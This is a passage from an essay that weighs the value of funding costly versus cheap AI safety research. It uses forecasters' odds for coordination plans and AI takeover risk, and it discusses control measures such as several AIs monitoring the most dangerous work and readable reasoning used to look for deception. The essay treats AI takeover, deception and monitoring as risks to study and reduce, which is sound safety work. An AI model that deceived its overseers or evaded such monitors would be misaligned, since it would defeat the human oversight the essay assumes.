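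| Chance of strong coordination | Total value if partially coordinated developers adopt 4 times in 10 | Total value if they adopt 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0117 | 0.0057 |
| 5% | 0.0129 | 0.0069 |
| 10% | 0.0157 | 0.0097 |
| 20% | 0.0213 | 0.0153 |

The cheap method is worth 0.0100 in every case. If partially coordinated developers often adopt the costly design, that design is worth more than the cheap method even when a US–China agreement is very unlikely. The odds of an agreement affect which is worth more only if those developers usually refuse the design.

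The probability of outcomes between a race and a treaty is just as important. Hamamoto reports estimates by Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, for several plans the United States might follow. The table shows the range of odds given by five of the people who wrote *AI 2040*, along with Lifland's own median estimates of takeover risk.

| Plan | Chance of happening | Chance of an AI takeover | Value of moving one point of probability there from Plan D |
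|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown by the United States and China | 3–15% | 28% | 0.0047 |
| B: sabotage China and spend the larger lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 0.0025 |
| C+: slow down through national regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 0.0020 |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% | 0.0015 |
| D: race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% | 75% | n/a |

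Plans B, C+ and C all allow some use of costly designs without a treaty, and the midpoints of their ranges add up to 43%, more than twice the 20% in the imaginary example. Plan A's midpoint is 9%. With these odds and the rest of the example unchanged, the costly design is worth 0.0243 if partially coordinated developers adopt it four times in ten, and 0.0114 if they adopt it one time in ten. The lower value is still slightly more than the cheap method's. However, Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures, and the middle plans differ a good deal in how much delay they allow.

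The team members disagree sharply about how dangerous each plan is, but much less about the differences between plans. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a takeover at about 90% under Plan D and 70% under Plan C, while Greenblatt puts it at about 45% and 20%. Plan C therefore lowers the risk by about 20 points in Kokotajlo's estimates and 25 points in Greenblatt's. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different parts of the project, which may define the plans slightly differently. But the marginal value of research depends on differences in risk, so an optimist and a pessimist could reasonably fund the same research.

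Estimates of what an agreement would achieve are also unstable. Greenblatt's original figures were 45% for Plan D and 7% for Plan A, so moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A was worth 0.0038. His more recent estimate for Plan A is about 19%, which lowers that value to 0.0026. A funder who had relied on the earlier figure would have overvalued work on an agreement by almost half.

### The case for assuming that companies will pay little

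Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks safety researchers "focus way too much" on worlds with enough political will to adopt very costly and inconvenient techniques. He offers two explanations. Employees of AI companies know roughly how much delay their employers would tolerate, but they avoid describing it accurately because that would make the company look reckless. People outside the companies are reluctant to discuss worlds in which companies adopt only low-cost protections, because they fear making those worlds seem acceptable. They also hope that asking for a lot will make a smaller request look reasonable.

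Shlegeris concludes that researchers give safety cases and other high-assurance methods more attention than their chance of use deserves. In the formula, he thinks people set $A_w$ too high. His explanations give reasons why people might overestimate adoption, but not by how much. Companies have so far given up days or weeks, which is better evidence for his view.

The same doubt applies to easier methods. Shlegeris has also said that researchers now know of about 40 measures, none of them very hard, that would probably remove most of the problem, but that he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score in 2024, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%.

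If developers adopt the cheap method in the example 20% of the time instead of 50%, its value falls from 0.0100 to 0.0040. The costly design is then worth more than twice as much, even if partially coordinated developers adopt it only 10% of the time. So a funder who accepts Shlegeris's pessimism has to apply it to both kinds of method. The costly design does badly only if companies refuse mainly because of cost. If they refuse because nobody has made them pay attention, cost matters less.

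Greenblatt reached a related conclusion when he proposed his ladder of plans. He thought effort should mainly go towards making Plans C and D work better, and emphasised the role of companies' staff and leaders. That favours designs that fit within the leading company's lead more than designs that need a treaty, though it doesn't exclude every costly method.

### Giving up alignment research to campaign for a halt

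Some advocates of a halt would go further and stop most technical work. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 strategy update from MIRI, according to which Yudkowsky and Soares believed people should not attempt technical alignment until they had enhanced their own intelligence. Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into how AI models work internally, so his position may be less absolute than the update suggests. Supporters of this view also argue that the measures needed for a halt, such as monitoring data centres, would help against terrorism and other dangers that the formula leaves out.

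Suppose someone who holds this view puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.95 without a halt and 0.10 with one, and thinks no safety design would help. Moving one percentage point of probability to a halt is then worth 0.0085, so a campaign that moves two points is worth more than the costly design in the original example. With the original numbers, each point is worth only 0.0021, and a campaign would have to move nearly eight points to match that design.

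A funder who gives each view an even chance of being right would value the costly design at 0.0078 and each point a campaign adds to the odds of a halt at 0.0053. The choice then depends on whether the same money spent on a campaign would raise those odds by more than about one and a half points, and nobody knows how far a campaign can move them.

Carlsmith thinks abandoning technical work would be a mistake. He accepts that someone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades could save humanity should concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. He thinks technical work could make a real difference in many scenarios, with or without a large slowdown, and can also provide evidence that a slowdown is necessary.

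Carlsmith doesn't think a low chance of success rules out campaigning for an international ban. Many supporters of a ban admit that it is extremely unlikely and still call it the best available option. He replies that the choice depends on how much difference extra effort would make, compared with the same effort elsewhere. By the same standard, a costly design that developers will probably never use can still be worth developing if it would help greatly in the unlikely case that they do.

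### Why the research has to start early

A design can help only if it is ready when someone is willing to use it. In *AI 2040*, as Hamamoto describes it, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029 and at first pause all new training. Research and development resume in 2030 under the new rules. Officials would have about a year to decide which designs to require, so work on a design that takes three years to develop would have to start by 2027.

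There may be less time than that. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about two years from now. Under Plan C, the leading company would start using its lead around then, and a three-year research programme wouldn't fit into that lead of two to nine months. If the costly design in the example has less than about a 64% chance of being ready in time, it is worth less than a low-cost method that is already available.

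Doing this research early matters less if the world reaches a strong agreement, because people could do it then. According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimates that people would put about 200 researcher-years into safety under Plan D and about a million under Plan A. Ten people working for two years would add 10% to the total under Plan D but only 0.002% under Plan A.

Even so, an agreement might not last long enough for the research to finish. One of the people who wrote *AI 2040* puts the chance that it would break down or become seriously impaired within five years at 35–40%. If researchers working under the agreement would need five years to develop the costly design themselves, research done beforehand makes a difference only if the agreement fails first and developers keep using the design afterward. In that case, the contribution from strong coordination falls from 0.0056 to about 0.0021,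 and the total from 0.0157 to about 0.0122.

Some proposed research is useful only under a strong agreement. The AI Futures Project's list of suggested follow-up work to its *Plan A* scenario says that many of the proposals matter only in something like a Plan A world. If a proposal would lower risk by five percentage points in that world, and that world has a 5–20% chance of existing, the expected reduction is between 0.25 and one percentage point. The proposal could still be worth funding if the work is cheap or nobody else is doing it.

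Waiting has some advantages, since better AI may soon do the same research faster, and methods designed for today's systems may not suit later ones. Some researchers expect the safety tax to be low for the first AI to match human ability, because such systems would have few ways to take power. They expect it to be highest once AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then to fall as researchers learn how to build safe minds directly. If they are right, the designs that most need government help are for systems that don't exist yet. Researchers could do little to develop those designs now, but they could prepare ways to fund them.

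### How crowded each kind of research is

One more researcher usually adds less to a large field than to a small one. If every doubling of a field brings the same benefit, one extra person in a field of 50 adds ten times as much as one in a field of 500. So if 50 people worked on a costly method and 500 on a cheaper one, the next researcher would add twice as much to the costly method, even if it gained only a fifth as much from each doubling.

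Nobody seems to have counted how many safety researchers work on costly methods. The closest figures are for policy, where people who want more political campaigning estimate that the United States has at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate. They conclude that researchers are producing more proposals than anyone can present to lawmakers. If so, another proposed design mandate adds little until somebody explains the existing ones to officials.

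Technical researchers may gather around whatever is easiest to finish. According to *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, selection effects favour researchers who work on easy things, whether or not those are the right things. In its example, two new graduates each get a small grant or a place on a training programme. If one spends a few months on a very hard problem, they may have nothing to show when the money runs out, so the next grant is likelier to go to the one who chose an easier problem.

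This and Shlegeris's complaint could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Shlegeris is concerned with methods that are expensive to use, while the essay is about problems that are hard to solve. Having several AIs check every action would be expensive, but researchers can test it in a few weeks with existing models. A way to prove that an AI is honest might cost almost nothing to use but take decades to find. Research into expensive methods that are easy to study could therefore be crowded while research into hard problems is neglected.

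Companies also have their own reasons to develop cheap methods. Removing faulty exercises from training data makes a model both more honest and better at programming, so a company will probably pay for some of that work without a grant. If there is a 50% chance that companies would have developed the cheap method anyway, its value to an outside funder falls from 0.0100 to 0.0050. The costly design is less likely to lose value this way, because few companies will pay to develop something that would put them behind their competitors.

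### Which costly designs hold up best

If a design costs slightly too much for partially coordinated developers to adopt, lowering its cost can be more useful than making it safer. In the example, raising their chance of adopting it from one in ten to four in ten adds 0.0060 to the expected reduction in risk. Improving the design so that it removes 0.10 of the risk under strong coordination, instead of 0.07, adds only 0.0024.

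But wider adoption helps only if the system is safe enough to be worth releasing. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a safety improvement is large enough to persuade a developer to release a system but too small to make the release good for society. This can happen because a company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will release a system too early. $R_w$ in the formula is then negative, because the company would have held the system back without the improvement.

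Suppose a quarter of the adoptions under partial coordination are of this kind, and each raises the risk by 0.10 instead of lowering it. The contribution from partial coordination then halves, and the total falls from 0.0157 to 0.0117. If half of the adoptions are of this kind, the contribution disappears and the total is 0.0077, less than the cheap method. This problem is less likely to affect a design if developers would have released the system anyway, as they probably would during a close race.

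Designs differ in how far they depend on strong coordination.

| Design | Could partially coordinated developers afford it? | What would it add after a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks of the training data, once for each model | Yes, with a lead of a few months | Some, but a paused world could do it easily |
| Several AIs monitoring only the most dangerous work | Yes, with a lead of a few months | A safer way to run AIs that do research |
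| Reasoning in readable language, at perhaps five times the computation | Only with a lead of well over a year | A way to look for deception in stronger systems |
| Tool AI | Within one country, if voters accept the loss | Useful products while people wait |
| Systems with provable behaviour | No | Possibly a way to end the pause |

Monitoring the most dangerous work does well by almost every criterion. Researchers can test it now, and it could reduce the number of disasters during a race, when companies will be running powerful AIs anyway. The critics' objection is weak here because a company could use this design even if the world could not pause.

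The objection applies more strongly to tool AI, because rival governments would find a halt easier to check than a restriction to it. The value of tool AI depends mainly on countries regulating their own companies, and on how much people would benefit from it while waiting for something better.

Systems with provable behaviour are useless without a long pause, but the objection applies to them only partly, because the world would need a safe way to end the pause. Suppose such a system would cut the risk that remains after a pause from 0.15 to 0.03, and governments would use it four times in five. Leaving aside any effect on the chance of an agreement, it would be worth as much as the cheap method if strong coordination is about 10% likely, which is within the range that the Plan A team gives for its own plan. But this is also the research that a paused world would have the most time and people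 to do itself. Work on it now is most useful where extra staff later could not save much time, as with experiments that take years to run.
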